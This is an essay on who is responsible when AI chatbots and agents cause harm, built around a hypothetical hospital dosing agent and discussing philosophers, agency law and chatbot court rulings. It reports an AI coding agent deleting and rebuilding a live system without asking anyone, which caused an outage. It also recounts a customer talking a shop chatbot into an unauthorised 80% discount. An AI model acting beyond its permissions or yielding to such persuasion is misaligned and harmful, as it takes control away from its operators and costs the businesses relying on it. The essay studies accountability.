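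Butlin and Viebahn raise a dilemma for the view that chatbots are proxies. A person who reads out someone else's script is a mere conduit, and if chatbots are like that, so are talking clocks. A person who is free to interpret what her principal thinks makes her own assertions about the principal's views, but a chatbot with that freedom would need the very abilities whose absence led people to call it a proxy. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain what chatbots are doing when they produce sentences. It is less serious for the hospital's patient, who wants to know who is committed to the recommended dose. A conduit is enough for her, provided that somebody is committed to the recommendation it passes on.

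### What a speaker owes the listener

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (Löhr) argues that proxies can leave a gap even where a company clearly stands behind the product. When a drunk driver injures someone, society can hold him to account. Speech usually creates obligations to fewer people. If a man tells his neighbour that the bank opens on Sundays, he is responsible to her for the truth of what he said, and she is the one who can complain if it is false.

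Löhr imagines Alexa 2.0, a household assistant that keeps learning after it is sold. The manual warns that it will make mistakes for about a year. If the owner orders chocolate through it and gets socks, Amazon owes her the apology, because Alexa was only a proxy for the shop. But suppose she tells it to turn the oven on at six, it replies "Ok, sure!", and she comes home to cold food. The technicians find no fault, nobody at Amazon can explain what happened, and the manual did warn her. She has a complaint about a broken promise and no one to address it to. If the mistakes go on for too long, Amazon has sold her a defective product, but Löhr thinks that is a different complaint. He concludes that we must either extend the idea of responsibility to some chatbots or accept that they don't really speak, in which case we have no language for what they do. He finds the first option more attractive.

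In the oven example, the company's lack of control over a sentence doesn't by itself show that it isn't responsible for it. Customers hold a bank to what its clerks say, even though the bank doesn't control every sentence. A Canadian tribunal has made an airline pay for what its chatbot told a passenger. A company that sells an assistant before the assistant has learned its job could accept responsibility for its mistakes in the meantime, and a warning in the manual doesn't settle whether the company should.

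Löhr is still right that it matters who was told. The agent's recommendation goes to the doctor, so if the hospital vouches for it, it does so to the doctor. The patient may never see the agent's output. The doctor tells her that this is the right antibiotic at the right dose, and she can hold the doctor directly accountable for that.

### Quasi-testimony and apologies

We may also have more terms for what chatbots do than Löhr allows. Freiman and Miller call some machine outputs quasi-testimony. An output qualifies if it is in words or figures, if people designed the machine to produce it in a way that is enough like human testimony, and if it meets a standard close to the one we would apply to a person in the same setting. A recorded voice that announces a boarding gate qualifies, and so does the date printed on a photograph. An MRI scan does not, because it isn't linguistic. A listener's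 attitude to such an output is quasi-trust. She thinks the gate number ought to be right, and doesn't just predict from past experience that it will be.

The prefix "quasi" marks a difference, though Green and Michel object that it is pointless if the airport's announcement is an assertion. Freiman and Miller listed several differences, and some are now out of date, such as the claim that machines keep to scripts and can't change the subject. They also said that a person who testifies has moral worth and a machine does not, which few people would dispute even now. If a call centre's system tells a caller she is third in line, and the number was invented to keep her waiting, she has a grievance against the people who designed the system.

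The dosing agent's recommendations fit the definition well. They look like a pharmacist's note, and doctors expect them to meet a similar standard. As a result, they are quick to read and use, and a busy doctor can easily feel that a colleague has looked at the case.

Apologies are harder to replace. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes an exchange in which a user tells Microsoft's Copilot that one of its earlier answers cost him $130. Copilot replies that it is really sorry and wants to help make things right.

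A rote apology, like a bank's recorded regret for keeping callers on hold, differs from what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology. Someone who makes a categorical apology accepts blame for her own wrong, regrets it, and commits to not repeating it. Copilot's reply contains suitable words, but Copilot neither feels regret nor has decided to behave differently. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not they made a mistake.

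Pretending doesn't help with a chatbot's apologies, although it may help with its assertions. If a user treats a chatbot's sentence about train times as an assertion, she can check the trains and may learn something true. If she treats its apology as real, Magnus and colleagues argue, she only imagines things about the chatbot. They allow that apologies could carry information if a chatbot apologised more for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none, but even then it would have taken no responsibility.

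If the dosing agent displayed a message of regret to the patient who lost part of her hearing, the message would probably upset her more. She deserves an apology from people who can admit what they did and change how the hospital works. The hospital could use software to draft the letter, but someone there would have to mean the apology.

### Vouching for the dose

Vouching for the agent in general is easier than vouching for one dose it recommends. Freiman and Miller report a similar argument from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg about the thermometer. Its makers may assure people that it is generally reliable, but they don't assure anyone that this child's temperature is 38.2°C. By contrast, a friend who tells the father that the clinic is open assures him of that particular fact.

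They reply that human messengers often vouch for very little themselves. In their example, a policeman sends a paperboy to ask how his wife is, and the question reaches her through a woman on a balcony and a neighbour. The answer comes back the same way, and each messenger is responsible only for passing it on accurately. This is a good example, but the chain ends with the wife, who knows how she feels. As we saw, there may be nobody behind the agent's recommended dose who knows whether it is right.

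Sparrow and Flenady think a person can vouch for a machine without being able to explain everything inside it. It can be enough that she has watched it perform reliably over time and that her peers have reason to trust her judgement. She usually needs some way to tell whether it is working properly, and people who may rely on it must be able to assess how others use it. By that standard, the developer could vouch for the agent's results in the developer's own tests, but not for how it will perform on this hospital's records. The medicines committee could vouch for the agent's use in the hospital if the committee had run a trial on the hospital's own patients. It could vouch for the agent's use with patients who have weak kidneys only if the trial included enough of them.

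The pharmacist can vouch for the doses she checked, but she can conclude much less from that sample than it seems. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 recommendations a month, of which she checks 100, and that it recommends too high a dose for ten patients with weak kidneys. Each error has a 95% chance of falling outside her sample, so the chance that she misses all ten is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%, and she could then honestly report that she had found no such errors.

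That leaves the doctor, the only one of them with this patient in front of her. If she reads the kidney results and checks the dose against a standard table, she has her own grounds to vouch for it, and it no longer matters much that the agent couldn't. She doesn't need to know how the model works. If she hasn't read the results, she can honestly offer only the committee's general assurance, and she should not present it to the patient as a judgement about the patient's own case.

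Sparrow and Flenady warn that people who want to rely on a machine may hold someone responsible for its accuracy even if that person is unwilling or unable to vouch for it. It would be unfair to treat the doctor's signature as her word for the dose if the hospital had given her no time to read the record, or if the agent had used data she couldn't see. It would be just as unfair to hold the pharmacist responsible for the 1,900 doses a month that nobody asked her to check. The hospital can't fix this by adding a line to their contracts, because that would assign responsibility without supplying the missing evidence. Where nobody has grounds to vouch for the agent's doses, as may be true for patients with weak kidneys, the hospital should set the agent to recommend none and leave the doctor to work out the dose or ask a specialist.

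## Can it happen that nobody is responsible?

If nobody had grounds to vouch for a dose, nobody may be to blame for the injury it caused. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would make such cases common. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about autonomous weapons, long before he and Flenady described the testimony gap. Critics have since attacked almost every step of the argument.

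### From candles to learning machines

According to Matthias, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. Everyone knows what a candle normally does, and a manual gives the operator of a more complicated machine the same kind of knowledge. This knowledge gives the operator control, and by switching the machine on he accepts responsibility for what it does when it works as specified.

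A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns by trial and error to shorten waiting times. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings in response to traffic in the building. Nobody could have removed such errors in advance either, because the system learns by making them.

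Sparrow imagines an aircraft that chooses its own targets and deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps to avoid having to guard them. The programmers could not control a machine designed to choose for itself, and if they warned the army about its limitations, responsibility passes to those who used it anyway. But the machine chose the target, not the officer who sent it, and Sparrow thinks nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be responsible themselves.

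Without the lifts and aircraft, the argument has four premises:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she had control over what caused it and knew, or could have known, what would follow.
2. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
3. No human being controlled this particular output or could have foreseen it.
4. Somebody ought to answer for the harm.

If all four are true, nobody is responsible even though somebody ought to be. The first three alone would show only that nobody is to blame, which is also true when lightning strikes a house.

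### Blame and other kinds of responsibility

The first premise is about blame, but the fourth is about answering for a harm, which may require less than blame does. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard challenges the first premise by distinguishing several kinds of responsibility, including attributability, answerability and accountability, which were discussed earlier. A hospital can owe an explanation for an error that was not its fault, so control and knowledge may be necessary for blame but not for every kind of responsibility.

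This narrows the gap but does not close it. The patient's family may reply that they have heard plenty of explanations and still want to know whose fault it was.

Fewer writers attack the second premise. List hopes that some machines will one day be fit to be responsible, and The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the claim that there would be nobody to punish when a robot does harm. But if the agent believes nothing, the premise is fairly secure, and blaming the agent anyway can make matters worse. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) calls a responsibility gap an "ethics sink" when people hide it by mistaking an unsuitable thing for a moral agent. A hospital that tells the family "the system made a mistake" may have stopped looking for the people who could have prevented it.

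### Who controlled the output?

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), argues that commanders do have control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. He thinks superiors can be responsible because they are in command, and an officer can command soldiers without choosing their every move. Similarly, the medicines committee does not control individual recommendations, but it can forbid the agent to recommend doses for patients with weak kidneys.

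Sætra (2021), in *Confounding Complexity of Machine Action*, argues that learning machines are unpredictable only in practice. DeepMind's team could not foresee the moves its program AlphaGo used to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but a far more powerful mind could have worked them out from the program. This argument doesn't help much in assigning responsibility, because whether it is fair to blame people depends on what they can foresee. Sætra's more promising claim is that unpredictability wouldn't excuse the designers anyway, since the machine is a tool they made for their own purposes.

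In 2004, Matthias was mainly worried about machines that keep learning while in use. Many agents now run on a language model whose training has finished, so a hospital can test the same version its doctors will use. Testing still doesn't give full control because, as Matthias pointed out, people can't directly read what a neural network has stored and have to infer it from how the network responds to inputs. No trial can include every combination of illnesses, drugs and badly written notes.

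Sparrow saw that the problem could arise with recommendations too. He describes a fighter pilot whose screen shows icons that software has marked as friend or foe. If the software is wrong, it is unclear whether we can hold the pilot responsible for firing. Perhaps we can't if the pilot had only seconds to decide. But a doctor who has the kidney results in front of her and time to read them could have avoided the harm, even if she never made the decision her own, so the third premise is false in her case.

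Sparrow's argument also depends on the machine having something like beliefs and desires, so that his aircraft bombs the soldiers for reasons of its own. He accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon would be close to firing long-range artillery, where the officer remains responsible for the decision to fire even when shells land off target. An agent that believes nothing is much more like artillery than like a child soldier, so Sparrow has less reason to find a responsibility gap there. This is odd, since people often worry that nobody is responsible precisely because the agent believes nothing.

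### Tracing the harm to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to control his car by the time he hits a cyclist. People blame him anyway, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing. Porter traces unforeseen harms back to the decision to delegate to a machine. If that is right, the third premise can be true of the agent's output without excusing anyone, because somebody had control and knowledge earlier.

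Matthias partly anticipates this. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but he treats that as a separate matter. He also dismisses statistical knowledge, arguing that even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, this doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility.

Not knowing which patients the agent will get wrong doesn't seem to free the hospital's committee of responsibility. Someone who fires into a crowd is responsible for the injuries he causes, even if he didn't know whom he would hit. Suppose the agent recommends too high a dose once in 200 cases, and the hospital uses it 2,000 times a month. If the errors are independent, the chance of a month without any is 0.995 to the power of 2,000, or about one in 23,000, so the committee can be practically certain that some will occur.

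One of Matthias's own examples supports tracing. Researchers had built a system to diagnose lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. It classed doubtful cells as cancerous, so it rarely missed a cancer but more often gave healthy people false alarms. Matthias says the programmer did the best he could and is not responsible for the false alarms if the system's limitations are known. It would be better to say that the programmer is responsible for them and has a good justification. He decided which way the system would err, and he could defend that decision to a healthy patient who had thought for a month that she was dying.

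Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen roughly this kind of harm when she made the earlier choice. Manuel Vargas, in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), describes a man who set out as a teenager to become a jerk because jerks were popular. Years later, he lays off employees very cruelly. He seems responsible for this, but at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen it.

Whether the hospital is responsible depends largely on how general its foresight can be and still count. Foreseeing that the agent will sometimes recommend too much of a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys is specific enough to act on. But something may go wrong with any machine or employee, so if foreseeing that were enough, the hospital would be to blame whenever a competent doctor made a mistake.

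The earlier choice may also have been a good one. Human doctors make dosing errors too. If the agent makes fewer, and the hospital took sensible precautions, the committee is responsible for taking a risk it was right to take, and blaming the committee would be unfair.

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, in *Technologically Blurred Accountability?* (2018), argue more generally against the third premise. They think everyday ideas of accountability are robust enough to deal with new technology, so an unfamiliar machine is no reason in itself to conclude that nobody qualifies. We already know how to judge people who keep dangerous dogs or give a difficult job to an untrained assistant.

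Sætra also warns that if unpredictability excused designers, they could escape responsibility by making their systems harder to predict, and they would take more risks at other people's expense. This is a good reason to make companies bear the costs, but it isn't evidence that a particular designer deserves blame. Strict liability could remove the incentive without blaming anyone.

### Accidents without culprits

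Matthias himself gives a counterexample to the fourth premise. In his example, a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society pays for the loss through taxes and insurance, as it does for other accidents. He doesn't count this as a responsibility gap. If the vehicle had steered itself into the same hole, it is hard to see why someone would then have to be responsible.

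Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible for the deaths they cause. He thinks we owe it even to our enemies that someone takes responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that otherwise we treat them like vermin. His argument is persuasive about killing, but a hospital doesn't decide to injure anyone. Still, an injured patient can fairly say that the hospital owes her a serious response, especially if using the agent saved it money.

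Peter Königs in effect disputes the fourth premise in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022). He challenges people who worry about gaps to say when they occur and why they are bad. He considers two main worries, that gaps have harmful consequences and that they violate the rules of just war, and finds neither convincing.

In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue against both the third and fourth premises. They say some harms are blameless, so nobody needs to take the blame for them. Blame for other harms belongs indirectly to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp therefore see no responsibility gap in either case. They worry more about a "control gap", where a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. This idea is more useful to a medicines committee, which can estimate the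 risk and reduce it before anyone is hurt.

The fourth premise may appeal to people partly because they are angry. John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), worried that people would want to punish someone for the harm a robot did and find nobody who deserved it. Their wanting a culprit doesn't mean there is one. But a family can also want an explanation and compensation, and the hospital may owe the family both of these even after a pure accident.

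### When everyone has a small share

A harm can also have so many contributors that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described this as the problem of many hands, which arises in government because many officials contribute to what it does. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, adds a problem of "many things", because many pieces of technology contribute too. The dosing agent depends on a language model, the hospital's record system and the laboratory's equipment, and each may come from a different company.

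Giessler (2026), in the seminar slides *AI Agents & Autonomous Action*, credits the philosopher Luciano Floridi with the term "responsibility evaporation", which can occur when responsibility for harm is split into shares too small to make anyone act on them. The user wanted the task done but not the harm. The organisation that deployed the agent configured it but didn't choose the specific act, and the developer built the system without intending this behaviour. Each of them meets the conditions for responsibility to some extent, whereas in the cases Matthias describes, nobody does.

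This assumes that each person's share of responsibility shrinks as more people are involved, like shares of a restaurant bill. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases every victim's pain by an unnoticeable amount, and who together cause agony. It would be absurd to conclude that each torturer has done almost nothing wrong, so adding people doesn't automatically reduce what each is responsible for.

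But Parfit's torturers know what they are doing together. Suppose that the committee forgot to ask the developer one question, the pharmacist dismissed an odd dose as a fluke, and the doctor skimmed the record at the end of a long shift. Each lapse is minor, and each of them may deserve only mild blame. Köhler and colleagues count it as a gap when people are accountable, but less so than the harm seems to call for. It is doubtful that this is a real problem. A driver who looks away for a second usually gets home safely, and if he hits a child, he is no more careless even though the result is far worse.

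*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed AI gap is either the problem of many hands or a question about whether groups can be responsible. If a hospital can be responsible as an organisation, as List thinks, it can be at fault for a system in which small lapses easily combine, even if no member of staff is seriously at fault.

Sometimes nobody seems responsible only because nobody has looked carefully. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a defect in December 2025, deleted and rebuilt a live system without asking anyone, which led to a 13-hour outage. Amazon called this user error because an engineer's permissions were too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that no human could have prevented the failure. But by their own account, Amazon required two people to approve such changes and had never extended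 the rule to AI agents. Perhaps nobody could have prevented the failure once the agent was at work, but someone could have extended the rule or narrowed the permissions beforehand.

Such histories are harder to reconstruct when agents pass work to one another. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a chain of responsibility may then have no single end. A single end may not be necessary, since several people can each be responsible for a different decision.

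### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another proposal is to fill the gap by agreement. In the debate about weapons, some philosophers have suggested that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility beforehand for whatever the machines do, even if only her promise connects her to a particular death. Sparrow's wording gives this some support, because he asks that someone either accept responsibility or be a person others can hold responsible.

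However, agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty. A mother might offer to serve her son's prison sentence, but a court that accepted would be punishing the wrong person. Financial liability is different, since an insurer can agree to pay for damage it had nothing to do with.

Maximilian Kiener, in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), rejects the idea that a commander can make herself liable to blame and punishment in this way. He defends the more modest proposal that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system causes. They can do this before or after the harm simply by saying so, much as a patient gives consent.

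In our example, the hospital's medical director could publicly promise to answer for the agent's errors, including those nobody expects. Her promise wouldn't be evidence that any dose was right, but after an injury the family would know whom to see, and she couldn't send them away by saying that nobody could have foreseen the error. To keep the promise, she would need access to the agent's logs and the power to change its settings or switch it off. If the hospital gave the job to a junior manager without those powers, the manager could only apologise for the agent's errors.

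### The same injury twice

Suppose first that this kind of error is known. The developer warns in its report that the agent sometimes recommends too high a dose for patients with weak kidneys. The committee reads the report and approves the agent for everyone, without an extra check.

Now suppose nobody knew of this kind of error. The hospital tried the agent on 3,000 patients, including several hundred with weak kidneys, and found no mistakes. Then an unusual phrase in a dietitian's note leads the agent to treat an old kidney result as the latest one. It displays the old result next to a dose that would have been right for that result. The doctor compares the two, as the hospital trained her to do, and signs. The patient loses part of her hearing, as before.

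None of the philosophers above discusses this hospital, but their arguments imply roughly the following.

| Position | Error of a known kind | Error of an unknown kind |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | The developer gave warning, so it is not responsible. An error rate alone makes nobody responsible for this dose. | Nobody is responsible, and this is a gap. |
| Sparrow | The hospital is responsible, because it knew the limitation and used the agent anyway. | The hospital is responsible if the agent is merely unpredictable. Nobody is if the agent really makes its own choices. |
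| Tracing | The committee is to blame for its approval. | The trail leads to a careful decision, so nobody is to blame. |
| Himmelreich | The hospital had control, and it also had the knowledge that blame requires. | The hospital had control over the agent's use but lacked the knowledge. |
| Köhler and colleagues | By everyday standards, the hospital is accountable for a careless approval. | Everyday standards find no fault, so there is nothing left to explain. |
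| Tigard | The hospital is both blameworthy and answerable. | Nobody is blameworthy, but the hospital is still answerable. |
| Königs | There is no gap. | There may be a gap, but it is unclear why that would be bad. |
| Hindriks and Veluwenkamp | Those who allowed too great a risk deserve indirect blame. | The harm is blameless if the overall risk was acceptable. |
| Responsibility evaporation | Several people share responsibility, but the committee's share is hard to overlook. | Every share is too small to matter. |
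| Accepting responsibility in advance | The director must answer for the error, and the committee is to blame as well. | The director must answer for the error, although she is not guilty of anything. |

Nearly all of them except Matthias find someone responsible in the first case, and he doesn't only because he sets statistical knowledge aside. The second case is harder. Even if a trial of 3,000 patients turns up no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 2,000 recommendations a month, that would mean about two errors. The committee could therefore have known that some errors might remain, but it could not have known that a dietitian's note would cause one.

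Nobody seems to be to blame for the second injury if the agent was at least as safe as the doctors working without it and the hospital was watching for errors the trial had missed. The hospital should still explain what happened and help the patient. Once it has found out about the dietitian's note, it can't use the same excuse again, because the next such error will be of a known kind.

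## What does authorising an agent make someone answerable for?

In both versions of the injury, the search for someone responsible led back to the committee that had authorised the agent. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes used the idea that authorising an act makes it your own to explain how one ruler can act for a whole people. Lawyers use a similar idea to decide when a company must keep a promise its salesman made.

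### Actors and authors

Hobbes borrowed his terms from the theatre. An actor is someone who speaks or acts in another person's name. If that person owns the words or actions, as he might own land, he is their author, and the actor has authority from him. An agreement the actor makes with that authority binds the author as firmly as if he had made it himself.

Someone who authorises an actor is answerable only for what he authorised the actor to do. Hobbes warned that anyone who deals with an actor without knowing what authority the actor has does so at his own risk. If the actor falsely claimed to have authority, the agreement binds only the actor.

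These rules work well enough between people. If a steward sells his master's horse without permission, the buyer can at least demand his money back from the steward. But Hobbes denied that inanimate things can be authors. His examples include a hospital, whose governors have to give authority on its behalf. So if an AI agent makes a promise that nobody authorised, his rules leave the customer with no one to hold answerable, because the agent can't be the promise's author.

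Sætra applies Hobbes to machines in a way that avoids this result. He imagines someone who connects a gun to a program that picks 0 or 1 at random every minute and fires into the street whenever it picks 1. After a passer-by dies, the owner tells the police he had no idea when it would shoot, which nobody would accept as an excuse. Sætra adds that building the device might be legal, and that the crime is using it beside a street. He wants us to examine how carefully people developed AI systems, too, and how, when and where someone chose to deploy them.

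Sætra allows that a machine could be either a tool or a representative, and he thinks humans remain responsible in both cases. But the difference matters when something goes wrong. A representative can exceed her authority, and the person she represents may then disown what she did. A tool such as a gun has no authority to exceed, so its owner is responsible for every shot. A company that wants to disown its software's promises therefore has a reason to describe the software as a representative.

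Exceeding one's authority is also different from doing an authorised job badly. A cashier who gives the wrong change is still doing the job her employer gave her. Likewise, an agent that recommends too much of an antibiotic is still doing its job of recommending antibiotic doses, so the medicines committee has to answer for the mistake even though it never authorised an overdose. If the agent recommended that a patient stop her chemotherapy, that would be outside its job, and the committee would instead have to explain why the agent was able to put such a recommendation on a doctor's screen. And if a doctor used the agent for a child although the committee had limited it to adults, she would be relying on her own authority and not the committee's.

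### When a promise binds the principal

Agency law, which deals with people who act for others, protects customers better than Hobbes's account does. As with proxy speech, the principal is the person or company someone acts for. Lawyers call the one who acts an agent, but the term here will be "legal agent", to avoid confusion with software.

Actual authority covers what a legal agent reasonably believes her principal wants her to do, given what he has told or shown her. Apparent authority arises when the principal's own words or conduct lead a customer to believe, reasonably, that the legal agent may make a deal. The principal then has to honour the deal even if he had privately forbidden it. Ratification occurs when a principal learns the facts of an unauthorised deal and then approves it or keeps its benefits. He then has to treat the deal as if he had authorised it from the start.

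Suppose a hospital employs a booking clerk who may offer patients up to $50 to give up an appointment at short notice. She offers one patient $40, which is within her actual authority. She then offers another patient $200. The hospital has written to patients telling them to settle such matters with the clerk, without mentioning a limit, so this patient can probably claim the $200 through apparent authority. Even if that argument failed, the patient would have a stronger claim once a manager had read about the offer and given the appointment to someone else without objecting. The hospital would then have taken the benefit of the deal and could hardly refuse to pay for it.

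Now suppose the hospital replaces the clerk with an AI agent. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that apparent authority should apply in much the same way to customer-service chatbots. A business puts its name on the chatbot and gives it an official job, and customers can't see what its instructions permit. The business can test and monitor the chatbot, so it is in the best position to prevent the harm. Hinojosa also argues that a standard disclaimer should not release the business from responsibility, since the business invites customers to rely on the chatbot.

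She describes actual authority as the scripts and protocols a business gives the program. That is a natural way to talk about permissions, but it doesn't quite fit the legal definition, which depends on what the legal agent reasonably believes. An AI agent that believes nothing can't have actual authority in that sense. Apparent authority is easier to extend to software because only the customer has to believe anything.

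### Why software makes a poor legal agent

The rest of agency law fits software less well. An agency relationship begins when both sides agree to it, and software can't agree to anything. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction unexpectedly.

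A legal agent also owes her principal loyalty. If a hospital's buyer took secret commissions from a drug company, she would breach that duty and have to hand over the money. A dosing agent might favour the same company's drugs because of how its developer trained it, but it would have betrayed nobody and have no commission to hand over. The hospital's complaint would be against the developer.

Neither the hospital nor the patient can sue software, as they might sue the booking clerk. If she promises $200 without permission and the hospital has to pay, it can in principle recover the money from her. If the hospital doesn't have to pay, because nothing it did suggested she had the authority, the patient may be able to sue her for claiming an authority she lacked, which is close to Hobbes's rule about invented authority. When software makes the offer, the loss stays with the hospital or the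 patient unless a contract moves it to the developer.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court considered whether a software supplier could be an employer's legal agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination. The relevant US laws cover employers and their agents, and Workday argued that it only supplied software.

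In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let much of Mobley's case against Workday go ahead. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated the traditional job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others to Workday's tools. If that was true, she reasoned, Workday could be the employers' agent. She distinguished such tools from software that mechanically applies criteria an employer has set. She dismissed Mobley's theory that Workday was an employment agency, and she didn't decide whether the tools had discriminated against anyone.

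Her approach avoids most of the problems with treating software as a legal agent, because Workday can agree to act for an employer, owe it duties and pay damages. Her reasoning also suggests that a vendor takes on more responsibility as its product takes over more of the judgement, which seems fair. However, her reasoning concerned the meaning of "agent" in laws against discrimination, and other courts might not extend it to a company whose software recommends drug doses. Even if they did, the hospital would gain little, because principals usually remain responsible for what their agents do on their behalf.

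### An airline and two beauty doctors

Neither of the two best-known rulings on what a company's chatbot told customers relied on agency law. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to its answer, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket, but the answer also linked to a page that excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, but the airline refused to pay.

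The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records in one sentence the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, remarked that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and noted that the airline had never explained its position. Hinojosa reports the claim about a separate legal entity as the airline's argument, but it was Rivers's description of that argument.

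Rivers called the submission remarkable. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information on the site, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave false or misleading information, that it was reasonable to rely on that information, and that doing so caused a loss.

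The finding on reliance is persuasive. Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, and customers shouldn't have to check a company's statements against each other. The finding on care has less support. Rivers had no evidence about how the airline had built or tested the chatbot, because the airline supplied none, and he relied mainly on the contradiction between the chatbot and the page. He awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

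The ruling is famous but has little authority. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee wrote the airline's case. Air Canada also claimed that its contract terms protected it but didn't produce them. A better-prepared airline might have won on the contract, though its argument about the chatbot would probably still have failed.

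In May 2026, a more senior German court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, reached a similar result against a company that defended itself properly. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the case against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors. In April 2025, someone asked its chatbot whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered yes. Neither had completed any specialist training, and two other titles the chatbot gave them don't exist. A consumer association sued for misleading advertising.

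Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human had decided on its answers. The company said that an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on Aesthetify's own texts, which contained no false claims about the two doctors. It added that people know chatbots make mistakes and would also look at the doctors' profiles.

The judges accepted that no person had decided on each answer, but pointed out that a person had decided to use this chatbot in this form. They compared it to a program that drafts contracts from a customer's inputs, whose output Germany's highest civil court had already attributed to the company offering it. They also relied on what Aesthetify did after the association complained. It instructed the chatbot to answer questions about specialists neutrally and added a filter that blocked the German word for a medical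 specialist. The judges reasoned that a company that could do this so easily had enough control from the start. They therefore treated the false answers as Aesthetify's own conduct rather than that of a third party it should have supervised.

A company that can block one false claim after learning of it doesn't necessarily control every answer in advance. But the judges also thought this mistake was foreseeable. Anyone considering cosmetic surgery might ask about the surgeon's qualifications, and a careful company would have tested that question before the chatbot went online. The argument would be weaker against the hospital whose agent misread a dietitian's note, because nobody had reason to test for that.

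The judges also rejected the claim that customers distrust chatbots. They thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and they doubted that Aesthetify would have installed the chatbot if it expected customers to disbelieve it.

The court's order is against the doctors' company, Aesthetify, although DLA Piper's title describes the court as holding the doctors liable. The company must stop making the false claims and pay the association €260 for its warning letter. If it disobeys, it could be fined up to €250,000, and the court could detain the doctors as its managing directors. The case started in a higher regional court, which mostly hears appeals, because German law sends such consumer actions there directly. The judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling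 as not final in June 2026.

DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for what chatbots on their own websites tell consumers. That fits the results so far, but there are only two cases, and the legal rules behind them are narrower. Rivers required carelessness, even if he found it easily. The Hamm court only ordered a company to stop, which doesn't require fault, and a customer who wanted compensation would normally have to prove intent or negligence. California's AB 316 goes further against the companies' main excuse by barring a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

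### An hour of haggling

A customer who pushes a chatbot into making a promise has a much weaker claim than Moffatt. Hinojosa describes a small British business whose chatbot had no authority to give discounts. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading it to offer one and raise it to 80%, and the chatbot produced a coupon code. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer typed it into the comments on an order worth thousands of pounds and paid a deposit. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. The only source for the story is a Reddit post from February 2026, and no court has ruled on it.

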